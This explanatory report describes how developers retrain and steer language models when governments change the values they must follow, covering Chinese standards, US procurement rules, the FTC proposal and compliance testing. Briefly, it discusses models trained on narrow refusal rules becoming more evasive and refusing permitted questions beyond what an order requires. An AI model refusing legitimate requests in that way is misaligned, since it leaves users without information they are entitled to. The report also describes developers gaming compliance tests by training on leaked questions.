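# Retraining and steering AI models when governments change the values they must follow

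## What does it mean when a government changes the values a model must follow?

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. The companies that develop these models train them to behave in certain ways, for example to refuse some requests or stay out of party politics. At first the companies made most of these choices alone, but governments now make some of them, and governments revise their rules. When a rule changes, the model is often already deployed, meaning that the public or paying customers use it, and its developer has to make it follow the new rule instead of the old one. Engineers call the work of getting a model to behave as its makers intend alignment. Realignment is repeating that work on a model that already follows an earlier set of rules.

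In a hypothetical case, a country's medicines regulator, worried about overdoses, orders all public chatbots to decline every question about medicine doses. Someone who asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day gets a refusal and a suggestion to see a pharmacist. A year later, the regulator believes that these refusals send people to worse sources, so it orders the same chatbots to state the dose given on the official leaflet in the box. The drug and the leaflet are the same as before, but the regulator now considers it more important to get the dose to the person who asks than to keep chatbots from handing out doses.

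### How a model comes to have values in its answers

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the developer gathers a huge collection of books, websites and papers and has the program guess each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The program contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and the training nudges them after each batch of guesses. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for updating models, write the quantity that this training tries to make small as follows:

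$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, and $P$ is the probability the model assigned to that token. $L$ gets smaller as the model gets better at predicting what people wrote, regardless of whether the text is true, harmful or legal.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet follow instructions. Asked about paracetamol, it may well continue with three more similar questions, because many forum pages contain lists of questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that a base model also reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse.

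Developers make most of their deliberate choices about values afterwards, during post-training. They start with instructions paired with example answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that these examples have to show what a good response looks like. Developers then use preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use thousands of these pairs to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training shifts the language model's weights towards answers that score well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization uses the pairs to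 adjust the weights without a reward model, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

To follow the regulator's first order, a developer might write two answers to the paracetamol question, one that declines and one that gives the number, and mark the refusal as better. Reversing this for the second order looks like a small change on paper, since the developer could keep both answers, check the number against the leaflet, and mark the one that gives the number as better.

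A model trained on people's comparisons of answers picks up the preferences of those people, and *Large Language Models* lists the narrow population doing the comparing among the method's limitations. Large developers therefore write down what they want in a specification, a statement of how the model should behave. Examples are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which was written for Anthropic's models. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, told an audience at Yale Law School in March 2026 that a specification can serve as instructions to the model, but that its more important use is in creating and grading training data.

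Specifications often illustrate a rule with a compliant answer and a violating one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer sets out the plan, while the violating answer first asks the user to think through the ethics of the venture. Such examples have the same structure as a preference pair, and a government strongly opposed to tobacco would probably want the labels reversed.

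Two further layers, the system prompt and the filter, sit around the finished model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text each time the model runs. OpenAI ranks the fixed "root" rules of its specification first, then its own system-level rules and messages, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, and then users' requests. OpenAI acknowledges that those businesses may not know that a system message exists or what it contains. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's input or output and blocks or replaces text that breaks a rule. For example, a filter could look for the name of a medicine near a number of milligrams and substitute a standard notice. OpenAI mentions monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers outside both the model and its specification.

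Changing a system prompt or a filter doesn't require changing the model's weights, so a developer can do it quickly. A user whose chatbot won't discuss paracetamol generally cannot tell whether the refusal came from training, a hidden system prompt or a filter.

### What counts as a value requirement

A value requirement is a rule that a model's answers must express, avoid or balance certain values or viewpoints. Both dose orders qualify, even though neither mentions values, because one puts caution ahead of access to information and the other does the reverse. Developers also change their models for many other reasons, and some of those changes look similar to outsiders.

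Factual corrections are the easiest changes to confuse with value requirements. Suppose a drug's manufacturer lowers the maximum dose, but a chatbot keeps giving the old figure. The developer has to fix this, but nobody's priorities have changed. OpenAI classifies incorrect medication doses as "execution errors", in which the model may understand the task and still get it wrong. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction about training. Work on updating a model's knowledge usually treats old knowledge as factual memory, whereas a newly preferred answer may conflict with norms the model learned earlier.

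A factual correction is harder to distinguish from a value requirement when a government declares a disputed matter settled. An order to give the official death toll of a disaster, for example, reads like a correction. One test is whether the developer would still have to give the official figure if good evidence turned up against it. If so, the order requires deference to the state's account, which is a value requirement. By this test, even the second dose order is partly a value requirement, since the chatbot must state the leaflet's dose whatever the newest research suggests. Few people would mind this deference in the case of paracetamol, but the same kind of deference is required in cases where they would.

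Security fixes are simpler. Under the first order, users might discover that the chatbot gives out doses when they ask it to play a pharmacist in a film script. A developer who closes that gap enforces the existing rule better without changing it.

Companies also change these values themselves. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its specification around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and noted that sections on loving humanity and being curious had lost their place, though the new document seemed philosophically close to the old one.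 For engineers, such a rewrite poses much the same task as a government order, because models that learned from the previous text must now follow a new one. But OpenAI had more freedom than a company under a government order. It chose its own date and asked the public where it disagreed. It could also publish the text while admitting that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A regulator may not accept that admission from a developer facing a deadline.

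In practice the state's rules and the company's policy are hard to separate, because companies write legal compliance into their specifications. OpenAI's 2025 specification includes a commitment that users of its own consumer products should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. The first dose order would conflict directly with that commitment. But the same list of commitments limits how far local versions of the product may depart from the specification, with an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI also promises there to be open about significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour because of local laws. Mowshowitz found these commitments unchanged in the 2026 version, with more emphasis than before on not violating applicable laws. A government's order can therefore reach users through the company's own specification, and whether they learn of it depends a good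 deal on whether the company keeps its promise to be open.

### The legal forms it takes

Governments can impose a value requirement through a statute, a regulation, a technical standard or a procurement condition, which differ in who can change them and how fast. A statute needs a vote of the legislature, which usually makes it slow and public. A ministry or agency issues a regulation under a power granted by statute, and can amend it without another vote. A technical standard describes how to build or test a product. Following it is often voluntary on paper, but a regulator can make passing its test the practical way to get a licence. A procurement condition applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, though a developer that runs a single model for all its customers may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone.

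In a broad sense, a decree is any binding act of an executive or regulator that can change without a new statute: an order, a regulation, a standard with legal force, or a condition of purchase. China has relied mostly on regulations and standards, while the US federal government has relied mostly on procurement.

Governments can also apply informal pressure, which fits none of these forms. A minister complains on television about a chatbot, or an official calls the company and mentions a pending permit. The developer may react faster than it would to a statute, but there is no written rule, no effective date and very little for a court to review. Outsiders who notice that the model's answers have changed may never find out why.

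### Four kinds of change

The regulator's first order is a new prohibition. Chatbots that used to answer questions about doses must now decline them. Refusals are short and much alike, so examples are easy to write, and a system prompt or a filter can enforce part of the ban. It is harder to decide whether the ban covers borderline cases, such as "should I take this with food?" or a question from a parent whose child has just swallowed half a bottle of syrup. Training can also make a model refuse more than the order requires. Askell and colleagues write that teaching a model even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Their example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model that has to follow this rule even when it does the person no good may generalise towards protecting itself at the expense of the user's needs. They present this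 as Anthropic's current understanding, and the passage cites no experiment. If they are right, a year of training on dose refusals could make a chatbot more evasive about medicine in general.

Developers have to do more to meet a new duty to say something than to meet a ban. If the regulator had started with the leaflet rule and never issued the ban, developers would have had to supply the correct dose for each medicine, for adults and children, and for tablets and syrups. A filter that only blocks text would not have helped, because giving no dose would have broken the rule. Giving a wrong dose would also have broken it, and would have been more dangerous than giving none.

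A reversal is a change in which the new rule requires what the old one forbade, or forbids what it required. In the example, the second dose order requires models to answer after a year of training to decline. Chen and colleagues distinguish two problems that researchers tend to conflate. In one, a model loses good behaviour it used to have. In the other, two norms in force at the same time contradict each other. They find that most current methods address only the first problem. Many of these methods keep the model close to its earlier behaviour while it learns something new. This is sensible when the earlier behaviour is worth keeping, but in a reversal it also preserves the refusals that the regulator wants to eliminate.

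In the last kind of change, the rule stays the same and the regulator changes only how it tests compliance. Suppose that in the first year of the leaflet rule, inspectors ask a hundred plainly worded questions about common painkillers. The next year they add slang, misspellings and children's medicines, and they stop accepting answers that bury the dose under warnings. A model that passed the first year now fails. A company that watches only the official gazette would miss this change, and so would a historian who searched the statutes to find out when chatbots began to answer differently.

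### A day for the text, longer for the model

A regulator can replace "decline" with "state the dose" in an order and have the change take effect at midnight, but the model has no corresponding line to edit. Its habit of declining is spread across many weights that also shape its answers about cooking and tax law, so a developer who wants to remove the habit itself has to train the model on new examples and then test whether the habit is gone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes post-training in working products as a continuing process in which developers repeatedly revise preference data, safety policies and reward models. But according to Chen and colleagues, the standard procedure assumes one pass over a fixed set of preferences, and repeating all of it is impractical when a change in regulation calls for a targeted correction. Models can lag behind the written rules even when a company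 sets its own deadlines. OpenAI usually aims to write its specification zero to three months ahead of its models, and it gives several reasons for the remaining gap: training lags behind the document, sometimes teaches unintended behavior, cannot cover every situation, and can produce the right answer for a reason that doesn't carry over to the next question.

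## Which governments set values for AI models, and how often do the rules change?

China has prescribed values for chatbots since August 15, 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The US federal government has done so since July 2025, mainly through its conditions for buying models. The European Union and India have done so less directly. The four differ considerably in which part of the rule changes and who changes it.

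### China: fixed values, moving lists

Seven Chinese ministries and agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to uphold the core socialist values, twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. It also bans, among other things, content that incites the subversion of state power, harms the country's image or spreads ethnic hatred.

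An April 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a forbidden answer. The final text sets no fixed deadline, but requires providers to promptly stop the output, correct the model through training or other measures, and report the matter to the authorities.

Engineers can't work out from the phrase "uphold the core socialist values" which answers fail. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, gave more detail in a technical document in February 2024, which already listed 31 risks and set minimum sizes for keyword lists and banks of test questions. A draft national standard followed in May 2024. The final version is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025. The authorities issued it on April 25, 2025, it appeared on the committee's website on June 30, and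 it took effect on November 1. The drafting organisations include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so several of the companies that have to pass the tests helped write them.

The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. A company needs that registration to launch a chatbot in China.

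The requirements are in sections 4 to 6. At least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. Developers must filter all their training data, and they may not use a source if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must also bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which combines scientific accuracy and agreement with prevailing opinion into one goal. They need a procedure for repeating their in-house safety assessment after an important update to the model, but the clause doesn't define "important" or set a deadline.

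Appendix A sorts the 31 risks into five groups. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, worded much like the Interim Measures, the last of which covers any other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health. Five are commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly for services with stricter safety needs, such as medical or financial information.

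Appendix B describes reference methods for testing a service. It gives the sizes of the lists and question banks that a developer should build:

| Tool | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each risk to socialist values, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Test questions for generated content | 2,000 questions | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
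| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions | 20 for each listed subject, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | Monthly |

Both appendices are labeled "for reference", but a developer can hardly do without Appendix A, because the 90 percent requirement counts answers against its list of risks. The figures in the table are more optional. The body of the standard mentions a question bank only as an example of a measure that developers may adopt, and it requires regular updates to a keyword library only for models that run on the user's own device. Developers can't simply have a chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics, because it would do badly on the last row of the table.

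The reference methods also leave the developer a lot of choice. The minimums for each risk add up to 2,500 keywords, so the company decides what the other 7,500 cover and what to add each week, "in accordance with actual cybersecurity requirements". Every provider must employ monitoring staff, whose duties include keeping up with national policy. A newly sensitive subject can therefore start to affect a chatbot when the company adds a few keywords to its list, even if nobody amends the standard or publishes the change. A developer that has followed the schedule since November 1, 2025 has by now updated its keyword library at least 57 times and its question banks 13 times. Outsiders usually have to infer such changes from the models' answers.

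It is less clear how strictly Chinese regulators enforce the standard. In the introductory note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models. However, the note's examples of added detail concern personal data and copyright, and regulators may well pay closer attention to the political content.

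### The United States: a reversal, then a series of contract terms

In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the Office of Management and Budget (the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and operations) issued memo M-24-10. It required agencies to test whether AI disadvantaged particular groups, and to reduce any algorithmic discrimination they found, before using it in ways that could affect people's rights, such as in hiring or public benefits. This was only partly a value requirement, because it concerned the effects of agencies' AI systems more than the wording of a chatbot's answers. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and the budget office replaced M-24-10 and a companion memo on purchasing on April 3.

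On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the best-known label for efforts to prevent discrimination, as its example of a dogma. Such efforts had been a federal duty sixteen months earlier.

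The first principle mostly requires accuracy, and a developer could satisfy it by following the evidence even when it embarrassed the government. The second is a value requirement, because someone has to decide which positions count as dogma. It makes an exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily see, so a model may take a side if the user requests a partisan speech.

Russell Vought, the budget director, turned the order into instructions for agencies in memo M-26-04 of December 11, 2025. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. From the day it was issued, agencies had to require compliance with the principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies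 should modify existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend them. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

The principles bind companies only through these contracts. Agencies must make the relevant terms material to eligibility and payment, so they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

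Vought set no pass rate or number of test questions, whereas Chinese developers have to reach a set percentage. An American vendor has to supply documents that a purchasing officer finds convincing. At a minimum, agencies must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document summarizing the model, its system or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Where practicable, agencies should avoid requiring sensitive technical data such as model weights.

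Some agencies issued their detailed instructions well after the March deadline. The Department of Energy (2026) dated its acquisition letter May 8. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's guidance came out on October 20. John Tenaglia, who signed it, said that compliance was mandatory but that the attached contract language was flexible, so that each part of the department could fit it to the risks of a particular purchase. Vought's memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them.

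The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the rest of the government can use, has changed its wording most often. It published a first draft clause on March 6, 2026, a second on June 17, and the final language at the end of September.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, copied the two principles almost word for word, including the example of DEI, but required only "commercial efforts" to meet them. On request, the contractor would also have to implement, "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directives that the budget office issued during the contract. A new memo could therefore change what a model had to do mid-contract, without any negotiation. Another provision barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the company's own discretionary policies, but explicitly did not require anyone to retrain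 the model or alter its weights. GSA evidently expected companies to comply in other ways, perhaps by changing a system prompt or removing a filter.

The June draft relaxed the clause by dropping the reference to DEI, as the wording in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) shows. It also made the clause stricter by removing the "commercial efforts" qualifier, a change that *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) points out to contractors.

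GSA softened the text again after receiving more than 75 comments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias in the output, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful.

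The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". It can also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. Vought's memo remains in force too, so an agency may well add both principles to an order that already contains the milder GSA clause.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, although contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before formally amending them. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, formal rulemaking will follow, with publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public will then be able to comment again, and GSA could revise the wording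 again.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also has power over developers that do not sell to the government. In July 2026 it proposed to treat some ideological steering of AI models as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which already prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

The Commission argues that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose, so a company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other objective misleads them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the Commission's example of a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits do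 not count as deception, although a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often its model makes them.

A company may steer its model if it tells people so, prominently and persistently enough to change what they expect. A line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough. Arnold & Porter note that nobody knows yet whether a general statement, such as one saying that a model's answers comply with anti-discrimination law, would be enough. This matters for companies such as OpenAI, which already promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws.

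The proposal also brings federal policy into conflict with state law. The original version of Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act imposed broad duties on AI companies to avoid outputs with a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group, even if unintended. Colorado has since revised the law, but the Commission argues that the new version still exposes companies to liability when their customers use a model in discriminatory ways, and so may push developers to alter the model's answers. Developers who do this without adequate disclosure could be deceiving consumers, and intending to comply with state law would be no defence. Federal law might then override the state law where the two conflict.

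The weak point in this argument is the word "undisclosed". If a state requires a company to test for discrimination, and the company says publicly that it does so, the company obeys both laws. Arnold & Porter expect states to argue this. They also expect companies to object that "accuracy" and "objectivity" are too vague to enforce, and that choosing what a model says is a form of editorial judgment that the First Amendment protects. The Commission could answer that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims.

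In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to issue the statement within 90 days, or by March, but it came out on July 1 (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC (2026) approved it for publication 2–0 and took comments until July 31. The official record of the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) gives no effective date, and as of early December 2026 the statement still appears to be a proposal. Even a final version would mainly announce how the FTC intends to use an existing statute, but companies would have reason to react before any court had tested the FTC's interpretation.

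### The European Union and India

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, making it subject to the rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they create for fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, among other things, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, so they should start around the end of December.

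The law requires OpenAI to weigh certain values against each other, such as free expression against protecting elections from false information, and to defend the result to a regulator and an independent auditor. It doesn't prescribe what ChatGPT should say about any subject.

India's ministry of electronics and information technology changed its instructions on AI models within two weeks. On March 1, 2024, it sent platforms an advisory saying that their models must not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. The advisory also told companies to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models to the public. After the industry protested, the ministry replaced it on March 15 with a version that kept the rules on bias and elections but dropped the permission requirement. It was never certain whether either advisory was legally binding.

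### Pace and procedure

The number of amendments to official texts is a poor measure of how often a developer has to change something. In China, the values have stayed the same since 2023. A committee that included the main companies drafted the standard, which took fourteen months to go from technical document to final text and another six to take effect. But the keywords and test questions inside each company can change every week or month, and outsiders cannot comment on them.

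In the United States, almost everything happens in public, but the direction of policy can reverse. Each step from M-24-10 to M-26-04 needed only the signature of a president or a budget director. GSA asked for comments twice and visibly acted on some of them, but it chose a procedure that put the clause into effect before formal rulemaking. Vought's memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and a later president could revoke Executive Order 14319 as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order. The FTC is slower because it chose to publish a proposal and collect comments before deciding, and it has not yet decided.

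In the European Union, changing the law requires agreement between the Parliament and the member states' governments. But the Commission can designate another service on its own, and the yearly risk assessment gives each company an occasion to adjust its model without a change in the law. To change its rules, India's ministry only had to send a new letter.

A company that offers the same model in several of these places has to follow all of their schedules at once, and a change made for one government can cause problems with another. Under Vought's memo, a US agency that wants extra assurance may ask a vendor about any modification the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's regulation. GSA's March draft went further and would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of an award, whether they had modified or configured a system to comply with any framework other than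 the US federal government's own, including those of China, the EU or Colorado.

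## How does a developer turn a legal rule into something a model can be tested on?

To train or test a model on a phrase like "ideological neutrality", a developer has to decide what the phrase means for particular answers, write that down, collect examples, write test questions, choose a pass mark and decide who or what will grade the answers. The law leaves many of these choices open, so two developers who start from the same rule can end up with quite different models.

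### Interpreting the rule

The medicines regulator's second order, the leaflet rule, requires the model to state the dose on the official leaflet, which leaves some cases unclear. Paracetamol comes as tablets and as syrup, each with its own leaflet, and the user may live in another country. A user may also ask, "I've had six tablets since breakfast, can I have two more?" This is a question about doses, but answering it takes a calculation that isn't printed on any leaflet. The developer can ask the regulator about such cases, or decide them itself and hope that the inspectors agree.

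Vaguer terms leave developers far more room for interpretation. Vought's memo requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and a developer could take "neutral" to mean declining to pick a side, giving each side equal space, or weighting each position by the evidence for it. When the evidence strongly favors one side, giving both equal space conflicts with the memo's other principle, truth-seeking. Chinese developers face a similarly vague rule against harming the national image. If a user asks about the 2008 scandal over contaminated baby milk, a narrow reading of that rule excludes only false statements. A broader reading also excludes true but embarrassing details, unless the answer also describes how the government responded.

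Laws mostly bind firms, so many legal rules do not concern a model's answers. For example, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are talking to a machine. This is a duty about design, even though the result is a sentence on a screen. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, a method for testing models against any rulebook, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and had three language models decide whether an AI assistant could obey or break each one in a single response or action. The majority said yes for 68.0 percent of the obligations in specifications by OpenAI and Anthropic, but only 32.3 percent of those in AI transparency laws and 25.4 percent of those in rules on financial conduct. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, extracted 51 distinct rules from eight articles of the AI Act. Their software classified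 a third of the rules as testable, but none as testable from a model's inputs and outputs.

Value requirements are easier in this respect, because they are about answers by definition.

### Writing it into the specification

For the leaflet rule, the new line in the specification might read, "When a user asks about the dose of a medicine, give the dose on the current leaflet for that product and age group, before any warnings." If the order makes an exception for users who seem to be in danger of harming themselves, this line omits it.

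This kind of loss is common. An expert compared 56 of Rhodes and Singer's extracted rules with the original passages and found 94.6 percent of them faithful, but the extraction tended to keep a duty and drop its qualifiers. A test based on the shortened leaflet rule would penalise a chatbot for withholding the maximum dose from a suicidal user, even though the order intends the chatbot to withhold it. Rhodes and Singer point out that such tests overstate violations. Training on the shortened rule would be worse than testing on it, because it would teach the model to give that user the maximum dose.

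*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one way to catch details lost when software translates a rule into formal code. A second step, which never sees the original rule, translates the code back into English, and comparing the two versions should reveal a missing exception. The project also checked its translations against a language model's reading of the policy, but the same underlying model did the translating, so this check could miss a misreading common to both.

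### Alignment Studio and what followed

IBM researchers Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) published an early design for the whole process in *Alignment Studio*. They wanted an internal chatbot to follow the company's business conduct guidelines whatever employees asked it about. The guidelines contain 306 policies over 46 pages. They argue that training on the raw text may teach a model the vocabulary but doesn't give it enough signal to learn the policies.

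Their design has three parts, called Framers, Instructors and Auditors. Framers produce the training data. People first write a few situations by hand. Some comply with a policy, some violate it, and some leave out a fact needed to decide. A language model then writes many more. For the leaflet rule, a compliant answer gives the maximum adult dose, and a violating one only sends the user to a pharmacist. In an ambiguous case, a parent asks about "the pink syrup" without giving the child's age, and the model should ask for it.

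Framers also supply knowledge that the rule assumes but doesn't state. IBM's guidelines restrict working for a competitor, but an engineer has to look elsewhere to learn which companies are competitors. Achintalwar and colleagues record such knowledge in an ontology, a structured map of things and the relations between them, and check that every term in it appears somewhere in the data. An ontology of medicines, for example, would record that Panadol and Tylenol are both paracetamol.

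Instructors train the model on this material with reward models for the different values, and they use weights to settle conflicts between those values. Auditors then test the model on a small set of chosen cases. Next, human testers write prompts and compare its answers with those of a model that wasn't trained on the rules. If both models answer well, the prompt was too easy to show whether the training helped. If the other model does better, the new training may have done harm, and if both fail, the developer needs more or better examples. Auditors keep checking the model for as long as people use it.

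Later projects have mostly automated the Framers' work. Datla and colleagues' software finds passages containing duties, records their conditions and exceptions in fixed fields, marks which rules are testable and writes prompts for some of them. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) applies a similar process to 19 financial regulatory documents, with experts establishing the correct results. But *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey from IBM Research, concludes that someone must still break down laws such as Europe's data protection regulation into smaller requirements before a machine can enforce them.

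### The people who mark the answers

Human annotators often decide which example answers follow the rule, and they disagree even when the instructions are finished. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had two annotators label posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in the "safe" group but disagreed on 314 others, mostly over what counted as rude, intolerant or threatening. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged whether posts broke Facebook's written rules. Their agreement was 0.522, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.366 when they gave their personal opinions. The written rules therefore increased agreement, but annotators still often differed.

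Revising a rule can also lead to labeling errors. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests decisions about images under changing policies, reports that people easily misjudge a case when a small clause changes the correct answer. An annotator who has spent a year marking refusals to give a dose as the better answer may well keep doing so out of habit for a while after the leaflet rule is introduced.

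Tighter instructions can help annotators agree. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with unstated premises, and their agreement rose more sharply after the researchers narrowed the subjects that counted. One annotator remained inconsistent through every revision, and the researchers left that person out of the final round. These studies show disagreement and confusion over small changes, but they don't measure whether annotators drift back towards an old rule over several months, which a developer in this position would most want to know. The Standardization Administration of China requires companies to retrain and re-examine annotators periodically, and to have a reviewer approve every piece of safety data.

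### Pass marks in China and paperwork in America

Under China's reference methods, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from its question bank and puts them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must pass when people check them, and also when software does. This requirement applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't meet it by adding a filter. The company also tests the model on at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second.

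A larger sample makes it less likely that a model below the 90 percent pass mark will pass by chance. If 88 percent of a model's answers are acceptable, it would pass a test of 100 random questions about one time in three, but a test of 1,000 questions only about 3 percent of the time. Even on a large test, a model can pass while failing badly on particular risks, because the score combines them all. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 50 on each political risk, a model could fail every question on three of those risks and still score 92.5 percent if all its other answers were acceptable.

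A 90 percent pass mark would be a poor choice for the leaflet rule, since a model could pass while getting one dose in ten wrong. The medicines regulator would probably want separate pass marks for different errors, allowing almost no doses that are too high but more answers that put the warnings first.

American agencies rely on the vendor's documents and on complaints from users. Vought's memo accepts a general inbox for these complaints. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a question bank, but users have to recognise a bad answer before they can report it, and they are unlikely to notice that a summary of an unfamiliar subject is slanted. The vendor also keeps its own interpretation of "neutral" unless a purchasing officer objects.

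### A judge with its own reading

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Rhodes and Singer gave their judge the rule, the original passage, the question and the answer, and had it return one of four verdicts: compliant, marginal, violation or not applicable. They repeated part of the scoring with models from two other companies.

On a compliance scale from 0 to 1, the Google judge scored the models 0.037 higher on average than the original Anthropic judge, and the OpenAI judge scored them 0.098 lower. A single model's score varied by as much as 0.216 depending on the judge. Only two nearly tied models swapped places in the ranking. A regulator could therefore use such a judge to compare chatbots, but if it set a fixed pass mark, the choice of judge could decide which chatbots pass.

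A developer also has to decide how to score refusals. Rhodes and Singer leave them out of the compliance score and report them separately, because a refusal often means the question never tested the rule. Under the leaflet rule, however, refusing is the violation, and their method would give a perfect compliance score to a chatbot that declined 99 dose questions and answered one correctly.

### Passing without learning the rule

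A developer that knows the test questions can train the model on the answers. Suppose the inspectors' hundred dose questions leak. The developer adds the correct answers to the training data, and the model passes. But when a parent types "whats the most para i can give a 7yo", the model still refuses.

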